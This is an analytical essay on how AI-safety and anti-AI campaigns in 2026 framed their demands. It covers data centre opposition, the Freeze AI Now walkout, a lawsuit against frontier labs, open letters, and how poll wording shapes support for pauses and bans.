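There is some evidence that opposition to data centres can grow beyond individual sites. In Virginia, 41 organisations formed the Data Center Reform Coalition to coordinate opposition more widely. Some Washington campaigners want a statewide moratorium so that they can stop fighting county by county and work on permanent protections, and one told Common Dreams that resistance teaches people they can influence "the future of AI and data centers". *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, by Slade, Stockton and colleagues, reports a calculation by the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union that 77% of about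 266,000 votes on local measures in 2026 favoured restrictions.

However, nearly all of this evidence shows people staying engaged with data centres, not going on to support a pause in training or a treaty on superintelligence. Someone who opposed a data centre because of the water supply has no particular reason to care whether a company trains a frontier model somewhere with more water. Data centres give AI safety groups a much larger crowd than they could raise themselves. About 200 people attended the March protest that Understanding AI calls the largest AI safety protest in American history. But the groups can't assume that the data centre crowd shares their aim.

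### The Keystone XL precedent

Climate campaigners had a similar argument over Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline that would have carried up to 830,000 barrels of oil a day from Alberta's tar sands towards refineries on the Gulf of Mexico. Because it would have crossed the border from Canada, it needed a presidential permit, which gave campaigners one target and one decision. In August 2011 police arrested more than 1,200 people at sit-ins outside the White House.

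Critics who also wanted action on climate change thought the pipeline was the wrong target. In 2014 a State Department review concluded that rejecting any single pipeline was unlikely to change the rate of oil extraction much, since companies could use rail or other pipelines. The columnist Jonathan Chait had argued in 2013 that rules on power plant emissions mattered far more. Campaigners replied that a pipeline could draw people to protests when an emissions rule couldn't, and that delaying it would make investors warier of the tar sands.

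Both sides were partly right. President Obama rejected the pipeline in November 2015, while complaining of its "overinflated role" in politics. President Trump revived it, President Biden revoked its permit in 2021, and the company abandoned the project that June. Production from the tar sands still roughly doubled between 2011 and 2023. But the campaign recruited people who went on to fight other pipelines, and it helped make a project's climate impact a reason to reject it.

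Data centres are better targets than the Keystone pipeline in one way, because there are hundreds of them and opponents who lose one fight can still win others. But the Keystone protesters were campaigning about climate change, so they had a reason to continue after the pipeline was cancelled. Most of the people at Howell Township had come about the water, which would not give them the same reason to keep campaigning on AI.

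## Do vague demands help or hurt coalitions?

Campaigners can try to hold together people with different worries by wording a demand loosely, so that someone who cares about water and someone who fears superintelligence can both support it. Communication scholars call this *strategic ambiguity*. Eric Eisenberg's 1984 article *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* developed the idea and challenged the assumption that clearer communication is always better. He argued that an abstract goal allows "unified diversity", in which people agree on the words but interpret them differently. For example, the physics and drama departments can both support a university's promise of "excellence". Loose wording also lets leaders change course without admitting it, or deny an interpretation that has become embarrassing.

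Eisenberg wrote about organisations, whose members usually have other reasons to stay, such as a salary. Coalition members can leave whenever they like, and are most likely to when somebody has to write down the terms. The nuclear freeze lost much of its meaning when Congress drafted a resolution. The anti-smoking groups that had united against secret talks with the cigarette companies split in 1997, once they had a deal to accept or reject.

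A target can also exploit a vague demand by granting the interpretation that is easiest for it. Suppose three groups march together to "freeze AI". One wants no more data centres, another wants AI out of classrooms, and the third wants companies to stop training frontier models. A governor who restricts AI in classrooms can claim to have met the demand, and the second group may go home satisfied. The other two groups then have a smaller crowd and no gains. A precise demand would have drawn fewer people at the start, but this concession would not have divided them.

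### One slogan in fifty places

Irreplaceable chose a three-word slogan for its national walkout on 20 October 2026. The group's founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions. According to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), they wanted to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to win federal regulation. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 22 partners, including Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race as well as the Sunrise Movement (a youth climate group), National Nurses United, the Women's March and Food & Water Watch.

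The campaign page invites people to "sign the demand" to "Freeze AI Now". It quotes AI researchers who think the technology could kill everyone, then promises that the public will not give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives". The four items appeal in turn to workers, neighbours of data centres, opponents of surveillance, and people who fear extinction.

The fuller demand also sets conditions for ending the freeze. WTXL, a Florida television station, reports that organisers wanted developers to stop building new AI until ordinary people had more influence over its use and a share of the wealth it creates, and safety rules were stronger. These conditions match Irreplaceable's aims of a say, a stake and a slowdown, but none includes a way to tell when it has been met. A "stake" could mean a tax on AI companies, public ownership of shares or higher wages. Someone who wants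 only safety rules would also be marching for a longer halt than they need, because the freeze would continue until the public had its share of the money.

Local organisers and reporters adapted the demand further. A Boston organiser told Boston 25 News (2026) that the freeze should last until stronger safety measures and public oversight were in place, but did not mention a share of the benefits. In Washington, Fox 5 DC's headline, *Howard University students to walk out Tuesday demanding data center development freeze*, changed a halt to AI development into a halt to data center construction, although the article gives the three national conditions.

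| Place | What people there asked for or worried about | Who could act on it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver | A statewide moratorium and "real guardrails" on data centres | Colorado's legislature | Denver7 |
| Golden, Colorado | Cheating with AI, the climate, and jobs for new programmers | The college, for cheating; nobody in particular for the rest | Denver7 |
| Florida A&M University | Surveillance that uses AI, and employers' use of AI to reject applicants | Police, employers and lawmakers | WTXL |
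| Boston | A freeze on development; "Schools, not screens" from the teachers' union | Congress or the companies for the freeze; school officials for the screens | Boston 25 News |
| San Francisco | Rules from Congress; "Water For People, Not Data Centers" on a sign | Congress; local officials | KQED |

Few of these local concerns involve frontier training. If Colorado stopped new data centres, Florida A&M limited its cameras and Boston's schools went back to paper, OpenAI could still train its next model on schedule. The vague slogan let these people protest on the same day, but it gave them no reason to adopt one another's demands.

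WTXL reported that organisers expected the walkout to take place in more than 50 locations, and KQED afterwards described rallies across 50 cities and campuses. Neither figure measures attendance. In San Francisco, about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, far fewer than the roughly 200 who marched there with Stop the AI Race in March or the 150 at its November rally. This is weak evidence that the narrower demand draws more people, because the walkout was on a Tuesday and both Stop the AI Race events were on Saturdays. If every site had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, several times the size of the March protest. A broad slogan might therefore be better for starting many small protests than for drawing a large crowd to one.

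### From a slogan to a lawsuit

Within weeks, the partners were pursuing their own aims again. On 9 November activists from Climate Defenders and New York Communities for Change, both walkout partners, protested at Anthropic's Manhattan offices, where police arrested five people. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that they opposed Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public because they feared an AI crash could bring down the economy. Their objection is compatible with a freeze, but a freeze would not necessarily resolve it.

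Three days later, Irreplaceable's education fund and three other non-profits made a much more exact demand. According to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*, they asked a San Francisco court for an immediate order forbidding Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to develop or deploy any system more capable than their most capable current model. The groups argue that the companies break California's law against unfair business practices and create a public nuisance by releasing systems they can't control.

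The lawsuit supplies much of what the slogan left out. It names the companies, and a judge has the power to issue orders, whether or not this judge accepts the legal argument. Any order would be public, but its scope would still be arguable, because a new model could be better at biology and worse at programming than the one it replaces. The baseline would also differ between companies, so the leader could keep using a model that its rivals were forbidden to match. The order would not bind companies outside the case, including every Chinese one.

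The press soon loosened the definition again. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI* describes a request to stop the companies from developing and releasing new AI models. That would also rule out a small, cheap model much weaker than the ones already on sale.

When lawyers had to write the freeze as a court order, they kept the safety part but, by Athrappully's description, left out the public's "say" and "stake." Phil Aroneanu, Irreplaceable's founder, included both "say" and "stake" in his statement about the case, but it's hard to see how a judge could award the public a stake in AI under a law on unfair business practices.

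The list of supporters also changed. Of the walkout's 22 partners, only Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, joined Irreplaceable as a plaintiff. The other two plaintiffs, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, were not walkout partners. This looks like the shrinkage that critics of vague demands predict, but a lawsuit also requires money, lawyers and a willingness to answer the defendants' questions, and the other partners may support the lawsuit without joining it.

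The four plaintiffs gave quite different reasons for wanting the same order, according to their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*. Aroneanu spoke of Americans losing control over their lives and livelihoods. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen wanted the court to apply existing law to reckless companies. Brooke Istook of Heat Initiative began with chatbots that push children towards suicide, and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI worried that companies were handing AI research over to AI. In September, Steinhauser's group had wanted "a more measured approach" than the Sanders–Casar ban, but in November it backed a freeze.

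So a coalition can have mixed motives without having a vague demand. In Benford and Snow's terms, these groups disagreed about the diagnosis but agreed on the remedy. Opponents of the data centre in Howell Township did the same. One organiser, quoted by Understanding AI, described a crowd ranging from goths with nose rings to "grandmas with walkers", all of whom wanted officials to reject the data centre. Groups need vague wording when they want different remedies, and those coalitions are the most likely to break up when someone writes the remedy down.

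Like the nonprofits, some states have responded to worries about AI by seeking court orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that in September Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states sued to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it could ensure they were aligned with human values. A judge could grant any one of these requests without granting the others, and Florida's would let development continue under supervision.

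The groups most worried about superintelligence were also moving to a narrower target, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Africanews' *US* (2026) describes a November rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco offices where signs read "Ban RSI". Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* reports that Elliot Callender, a hunger striker at the same offices, wanted Anthropic to stop using the method, spend its money lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly. People at the Denver walkout had no need to oppose these demands, but they had come for other reasons.

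Campaigners against AI in schools have a more settled demand, and have already gained something. New York City has adopted a one-year moratorium on generative AI for many elementary and middle school pupils. On Election Day, Google announced that it would switch off its AI tools in schools unless administrators switch them on. Just over a week later parents, teachers and union members rallied outside Google's New York headquarters anyway, and Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) reports protests in six other cities on the same day. One coalition in New York wants two years and every grade. (Even here the scope was awkward, since Google counts its search engine among the AI tools, and schools could lose that too.)

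The school campaign overlaps with the teachers' demand at the Boston walkout, and concessions to it could divide the larger coalition. School districts and Google can satisfy a teacher who wants screens out of the classroom without any company training a smaller model. Early evidence indicates that parents kept campaigning after partial concessions, but they wanted more of the same concessions, not a freeze on frontier AI.

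### Three texts and the people who signed them

A petition or open letter raises the same problem in a simpler form, because each person decides whether to sign a fixed text. Three texts from the AI debate dealt with disagreement in different ways.

The 2023 pause letter's main demand, a six-month pause, was fairly specific, but its signatories also endorsed new regulators, tracking of large computing resources, watermarks on AI output, auditing, liability, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec contacted the first hundred signatories for *Why They're Worried* (2023). Relatively few of those they interviewed expected AI to threaten humanity's survival soon. Many were more worried about the speed of competition between companies like Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, and many doubted that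 a six-month pause would happen. The signatories who agreed to talk may not be typical, but the interviews suggest that a clear demand can also attract people with very different motives.

The letter's additional points put some people off. One person who thought a six-month pause would be good declined to sign because the letter implied that researchers could write protocols that make AI safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". They also distrusted the proposed role for governments, and said they would have signed a letter that argued only for the pause. Others replied that the main request was worthwhile and the rest could be overlooked. One pointed out that the letter asked for *at least* six months, so someone who thought no such protocols existed could read it as support for an indefinite pause. The phrase "at least" had some of the effect that Eisenberg describes, because it let people sign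 whether they wanted a six-month pause or an indefinite one.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 brought together people who agree on much less. About 90 political, religious and community leaders met at a New Orleans hotel in January without knowing who else was coming, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which is based on reporting by The Verge. The organisers kept the AI industry out. The signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Progressive Democrats of America, the broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader.

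Parts of their text are specific. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* reports 34 principles under five themes, some of which would make workable laws, such as compulsory labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. The News International's *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) also lists an off-switch for powerful systems, pre-release testing of products for harms like suicidal thoughts, and a halt to the race for superintelligence on the same conditions as the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

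The signatories of Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* made a much looser commitment, agreeing with "the spirit of the following principles". Drafters like such a phrase because a long, precise list puts off more people than any single item on it. If each of the 34 principles put off just 3% of possible signatories, and the objections were independent, only about 36% would accept the whole list (0.97^34). In reality the same people tend to object to several principles, so the loss would be smaller. Agreeing with the spirit lets someone sign despite two or three objections, without having to state them.

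The wording became even vaguer when the declaration went to the public. Ekō's petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, asks supporters to endorse only the five headings, such as "Keeping Humans in Charge". Its pitch is mostly about billionaires, and it names Elon Musk and Sam Altman. A conservative who signed the original over family life might not recognise the petition as the same cause. If the petition reached its goal of a million names, a legislator still couldn't tell how many signatories wanted to halt superintelligence and how many would accept labels on AI pictures instead.

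*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* did have some use. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI all signed it in March and sued together in November. The remaining plaintiff, Irreplaceable, didn't launch until August. Agreeing on something vague may have made it easier for the three signatories to agree on something exact eight months later, although they were all working on AI anyway and might have met through the lawsuit. A newer body, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, has more than 50 member organisations and a co-founder from the Future of Life Institute. Its work includes coordinating policy and testing messages, but it makes no demand of any particular official.

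*Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from AI company employees, got its signatures mainly by asking for very little. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and rules that would let governments "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. They wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" but did not ask anyone to use that option now. The letter had 1,224 signatures when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz analysed its wording in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

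Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, attributes its broad support to three choices. Its drafters separated preparing to intervene from intervening. They wrote about "pacing" and avoided "pause", "slowdown" and "shutdown". They didn't spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign without accepting any particular view of extinction. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, list Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence lab among the signatories. Google, whose staff had also signed, replied only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

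| Text | Main request | What a supporter agreed to | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Halt training of systems beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | The pause and a list of policies | 31,810 signatories with varied motives |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 34 principles | Their "spirit" | Unions, churches, conservatives, progressives and AI safety groups |
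| Pacing the Frontier, July 2026 | American support for tools that could slow AI later | Preparing, without slowing now | 1,224 employees, plus OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Lawsuit, November 2026 | No models more capable than each company's current best | That exact court order | Four non-profits |

The table doesn't show that vagueness itself attracts support, because some of the vaguer texts also make requests that are easier to accept. Amodei could sign Pacing the Frontier because it required almost no sacrifice from Anthropic. He would have had much more trouble signing an equally short sentence that told Anthropic to stop. Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation* doubted that the letter would achieve anything, since the government had shown little interest in regulating AI or working with other countries.

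The request that the government "support an international effort" is still vague enough to cause disagreement later. Paying for one study of how to monitor chips might count as support, and so might negotiating a treaty with China. The employees presumably disagree about when they would want their governments to use the tools, so once the tools existed, they would have the argument that the letter avoided.

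### Can AI's critics stay together?

Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, doubted in March 2026 that AI's critics could unite. They often disagree about the threat and what to do about it. Some campaigners against AI companies think talk of human extinction is a way to advertise the product, while some people who fear extinction think worries about AI's water use are mistaken.

The two camps have already clashed. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears that AI will cause human extinction, went to the February march in London that PauseAI ran with Pull the Plug. He thought most of the speeches "were frankly dumb" and didn't want to support what he described as a mood of generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies. In a Democratic primary in North Carolina, a political committee led by an AI safety advocate backed Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat a challenger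 endorsed by Bernie Sanders. Six months later, Sanders introduced the strongest bill against superintelligence that had yet come before Congress.

Stop the AI Race offers Lee a partial counterexample. He notes that its organisers left out the details of how a pause would work, which helped attract far more people than the 25 or so at earlier American AI safety protests. But Trazzi told Lee that they had not tried to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. They chose a specific request that company leaders and employees might support. Leaving the details vague while specifying who should act seems a better use of ambiguity than Freeze AI Now's.

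Leicht went further in September 2025, predicting that a safety movement would have to recruit people through worries about jobs, the environment and inequality, because few people join over complicated arguments about losing control of AI. Those causes are more popular and easier to act on, so he expected them to gradually take over. He called the likely result an "everything bagel" of populist commitments. Policy organisations then couldn't point to the movement as support for a safety law, since politicians would see that its members cared about something else.

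The October walkout fits this quite well. A legislator who read the local coverage from Colorado would conclude that voters wanted fewer data centres and less cheating. But the broader causes didn't capture Irreplaceable, because climate activists and unions helped to found it. Its focus has since moved towards safety, from a slogan about careers and backyards to a lawsuit about bioweapons, cyberattacks and systems that escape human control. Leaders can evidently steer a broad coalition towards a safety demand, at least when they are writing a legal complaint and don't need every member's consent. The suit is too new to show whether the members would campaign for that demand.

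Leicht also warned that opponents would dismiss public support as manufactured if AI safety funders had organised it. He credits the Senate's 99 votes in 2025 against a federal moratorium on state AI laws to senators' belief that opposition to the moratorium was genuine. Protos made the kind of attack Leicht warned about in a hostile article that tied Irreplaceable to the Center for AI Safety. Such attacks are easier to make when a coalition's demand is vague, because critics can ask what its backers really want. Publishing an exact demand leaves less room to speculate about the coalition's aim, though questions about its funding would remain.

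The opposition to that federal moratorium suggests an easier way to unite AI's critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Demand Progress and Public Citizen have gathered more than 25,000 petitions against preemption, which here means a federal law that would override state ones, according to MacKenzie, in *Coalition Petition Urges Democratic AI Commission to Oppose Preemption*. The demand is clear, and it also lets each group keep its own aim. Someone who wants rules for chatbots and someone who wants limits on frontier models both need states to keep the power to legislate. They never have to choose between the two. (Public Citizen is thus campaigning to freeze AI and to stop Congress freezing AI laws.)

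Campaigns that ask for something new can't avoid that choice for as long. Suppose Congress offered a national halt to data centre construction but no limit on training. Food & Water Watch could reasonably call it a victory, while Humans in Control would be little closer to a treaty on uncontrollable AI. "Freeze AI Now" doesn't settle whether the partners should accept such an offer, so they would probably have to decide in public, with the companies watching.

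## How does the wording of a demand affect public support?

If Congress offered AI's critics a weaker measure instead of a halt, most American voters would probably accept it. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 63% preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation, but only 21% preferred the ban to mandatory safety standards.

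A poll result on an AI demand is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked, and it helps to know who paid for the poll. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. The figure in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* comes from a survey the Future of Life Institute ran to accompany its own statement. Verasight, a survey company, sponsored the poll in its *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025). The other two polls in the table come from a university centre, Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), and from Fox News, whose poll Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

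| Demand | What people were asked | Sponsor, date and sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Favour or oppose "a temporary pause on developing AI systems that can outperform humans at most tasks", ending once tougher rules exist | Verasight, July–August 2025, 1,509 adults | 67% favour, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
| Pause and ban | Support or oppose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence (summary, not exact wording) | Data for Progress, September 2026, more than 1,300 likely voters | 68% support, 25% oppose |
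| Ban on superintelligence | Whether superhuman AI should ever be developed (summary) | Future of Life Institute, published October 2025, American adults | 30% say never |
| Ban on superintelligence | Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control (summary) | AI Policy Institute, June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | 82% agree, 8% disagree, 10% not sure |
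| Freeze at the current level | A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or no regulation (summary) | Same poll | 63% ban, 17% no regulation, 20% not sure |
| Freeze at the current level | The ban, or mandatory safety and security standards (summary) | Same poll | 21% ban, 66% standards, 13% not sure |
| Testing before release | Support or oppose mandatory safety testing before release (summary) | Same poll | 71% support, 13% oppose |
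| Data centre ban | No local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules (summary) | Same poll | 57% ban, 21% no rules |
| Data centre ban | No local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails (summary) | Same poll | 38% ban, 47% guardrails, 15% not sure |
| Data centres | Support, oppose or neutral on new construction in your area (summary) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 citizens | 49% oppose, 21% support, 30% neutral |
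| Speed or caution | Careful development to manage risks, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (summary) | Fox News, December 2025, registered voters | About 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

The AI Policy Institute's ban is a freeze in the 1980s sense, although its description doesn't use the word. Liability comes up only indirectly, in a no-regulation option that would have left users responsible for anything illegal. Only 8% chose that option over mandatory standards, but this isn't evidence of support for strict liability, because the option also removed every other rule.

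### What else is on offer

Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll seemed to support a policy in one question and reject a very similar one in another. 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can control it, but 66% chose standards over a ban on more powerful systems. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% gave both answers (82 + 66 − 100). These answers don't necessarily conflict, because "smarter than humans" is a higher threshold than "more powerful than today's", and people tend to agree with a reasonable statement more readily than they choose it over an alternative.

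The standards were also a very attractive alternative to a ban, because they included guardrails to prevent people from making bioweapons with AI and to stop AI from evading human control. Anyone who believed that a law could achieve this would have little reason to support a ban. People who campaign for a ban mostly think that nobody knows how to build such guardrails, so the question is worded as if the main point in dispute were already settled against them.

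Support for a ban on data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was guardrails. The ban's wording was identical in both questions, so the drop is fairly clear evidence of how much the alternative matters. The guardrails covered the AI inside the data centres and included help for displaced workers, but apparently didn't cover water or electricity bills, which neighbours complain about most.

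Support also depends on how long a halt would last. Verasight asked about a temporary pause with an end condition and said "some experts" had proposed it. All three details probably raised support. In a Future of Life Institute survey, only 30% said superhuman AI should never exist. Data for Progress combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so it is unclear which part drew the 68% support.

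Polls on the six-month pause proposed in 2023 showed similar shifts. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that tried to word its question neutrally, estimated that 51% of Americans supported a pause on AI research. YouGov, a polling company, found between 58% and 61% support with several framings, and 69% when the question mentioned a thousand tech leaders and their worry about "profound risks".

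### China, and people with no opinion

Fox News's question is a weak test of whether voters would accept falling behind China, because nearly every AI company already claims to practise "careful" development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a survey of 2,051 adults that September, reports that most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, but also preferred to slow AI down. Very few wanted to stop it completely. Many would presumably hesitate over a pause that China didn't join.

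But competition with China isn't most people's top concern. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 43% thought American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* describes a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute that worded the "better us than China" argument in five different ways, and most voters rejected each one.

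This suggests a demand that explicitly includes China, like Stop the AI Race's promise to pause if rivals do, would avoid the strongest objection. A direct test would ask voters whether they support the same pause with and without Chinese participation.

Pollsters also choose whether to let people say they aren't sure. Four polls in 2026 asked about the pace of AI. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), YouGov (2026), Blue Rose Research (2026) and the *Los Angeles Times* report. The last column leaves out anyone who didn't choose a pace.

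| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer | Too fast, among those who chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| Blue Rose, early 2026 | 57% | 26% | 2% | 15% | 67% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, October | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Almost nobody in AP-NORC's results is undecided. Its "too fast" figure is nearly the same as Pew's, but the other two answers add up to 35%, compared with 21% in Pew's poll. Some people who would have told Pew they weren't sure may have chosen "about right" when AP-NORC asked, although the eight months of news between the polls could also explain the difference. The polls support a campaigner who quotes the 64%, but not one who drops the undecided and claims that three-quarters of the public answered "too fast".

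Excluding neutral respondents also raises the share opposed to data centres, from 49% to 70% in Annenberg's poll. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which about two-thirds opposed new data centres, and Gallup had found seven in ten opposed in May. A poll finding that half of Americans are opposed and one finding seven in ten could therefore reflect much the same public opinion.

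Polls differ on which age groups are more worried about AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60, and ABC's poll also found that younger adults had a more negative view. The AI Policy Institute used panels that people sign up for online, while AP-NORC and Ipsos, which ran ABC's poll, recruit by random sampling. That may explain the difference, though the questions also differed. A group choosing a slogan for students would reach opposite conclusions depending on which kind of poll it used.

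### Should campaigners lead with extinction?

A campaign also has to decide which danger to mention alongside its demand. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) that leading with human extinction has failed to mobilise the public. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person picked the strongest and weakest message in each of fifteen random sets of four, and so saw each message about three times.

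Jobs scored best, and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect a hypothetical takeover with their own lives, but they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it mobilised millions in the 1980s, but they respond that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities.

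A preregistered British experiment by Social Change Lab, published in March 2026, supports the same conclusion. The lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harms scored 100, job losses scored 58, harms to relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index ranks the themes but doesn't show how many more signatures a campaign would gain by switching themes.

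So there is decent evidence from two countries that extinction is a weak theme for recruiting the general public. There are several reasons not to go much further:

- A forced ranking shows that a message is less compelling than its rivals, not that it puts people off.
- Three messages are a small sample of what anyone could say about a theme. One line about an AI therapist pulled the whole mental health average down, and a better line about extinction might have pulled that average up.
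- People can care about something without acting on it. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people worried about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility.
- Public mobilisation isn't the only route. ControlAI has won public backing for AI safety measures from more than a hundred British parliamentarians, and it talks about extinction openly.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, reading about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate problems. Some campaigners argue that it's wrong to hide their main reason for campaigning. Someone recruited through concern about jobs may also be content with a retraining programme. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this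 risk, warning that campaigns could stall at "shallow or symbolic interventions".

Public opinion may also be changing. The search data in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* end in September 2025, before the Hugging Face attack and the insiders' warnings of 2026. In the ABC poll a year later, 33% of Americans saw a high risk of extinction, which is far below the 73% for hacking or the 65% for job losses but is not a fringe view. The public responds better to "control" than to "extinction". AP-NORC's respondents were about as likely to give high priority to human control of AI as to protecting workers.

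Both message tests varied the harm, not the demand, so they can't show whether people would rather sign a petition for a pause or for independent audits. A researcher could find out by giving randomly assigned groups the same paragraph about AI, with a different demand at the end for each group.

### A clear slogan with a contested meaning

"Defund the police" spread across the United States after a Minneapolis officer murdered George Floyd in May 2020. City councils set most police budgets and publish them, so the slogan did well on three of the tests of legibility, but it failed on scope. Many activists wanted to move part of the money to services like housing and mental health care, while others wanted no police at all. In June, the organiser Mariame Kaba wrote a *New York Times* article headlined "Yes, We Mean Literally Abolish the Police".

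Polls that summer gave very different results depending on the description:

| Pollster | What it described | Support |
|---|---|---|
| ABC News/Ipsos | The movement to "defund the police" | 34% |
| ABC News/Ipsos | Cutting police budgets to pay for social programmes | 39% |
| Gallup | Reducing police budgets and shifting the money to social programmes | 47% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Moving some police money into officer training and local services | 76% |
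| Gallup | Abolishing the police | 15% |

The slogan "defund the police" seems to explain only a small part of the gap between 34% support in the ABC poll and 76% in the Reuters poll, though people often blame it. The Reuters question included better training for officers, so a police department could have kept much of the money. Within the ABC poll, dropping the slogan raised support by only about five points. Most opponents of "defund" seem to have disliked the cuts as well as the word. The slogan did more damage by letting politicians claim that everyone who used it wanted to abolish the police, its least popular meaning.

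### What happens if all AI becomes "super intelligence"?

The same can be done with "Ban superintelligence", because few people already have a settled idea of what "superintelligence" covers. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under half of Americans correctly judged whether today's AI can deceive people.

On 22 September 2026, the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, President Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would now say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". "We will only encourage superintelligence," he said. Common Dreams reports that he made the change because "artificial" makes the intelligence "sound fake", and adds that he seemed unaware that superintelligence already had a specific meaning.

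If the new usage catches on, even a spam filter will count as super intelligence, and a ban on super intelligence will sound like a ban on all AI. The CBS survey suggests that a ban on all AI would be very unpopular. A court would use the bill's own definition whatever the government calls its software, but hardly anyone reads a definition before answering a poll. Polls from before and after the change might also not be comparable, because the same question could make one person think of a machine that outwits humanity and another think of ChatGPT.

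Activists disagreed about what "defund" meant. In this case, an opponent changed the word after campaigners had used it in the Statement on Superintelligence, which now has more than 130,000 signatures. This has probably done little damage so far, because newspapers and pollsters were still writing "AI" in October. Trump's speech also helped his critics a little. Casar replied that experts warn superintelligence could kill countless people, "but Donald Trump says he wants to encourage it".

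Campaigners could describe the danger instead of naming it, because a president can change a name more easily than a description. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed with a statement about AI "smarter than humans", and Sanders has called on chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". These descriptions are longer, though, and "cannot control" would be even harder to define in a law.

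### Agreeing with a pollster and voting

People can answer a poll without facing any consequences, and politicians know it. When Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Sanders's call to pause AI, only one answered directly (*2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*, 2026). The Data for Progress poll, published a few weeks later, found that 72% of Democratic voters supported his bill.

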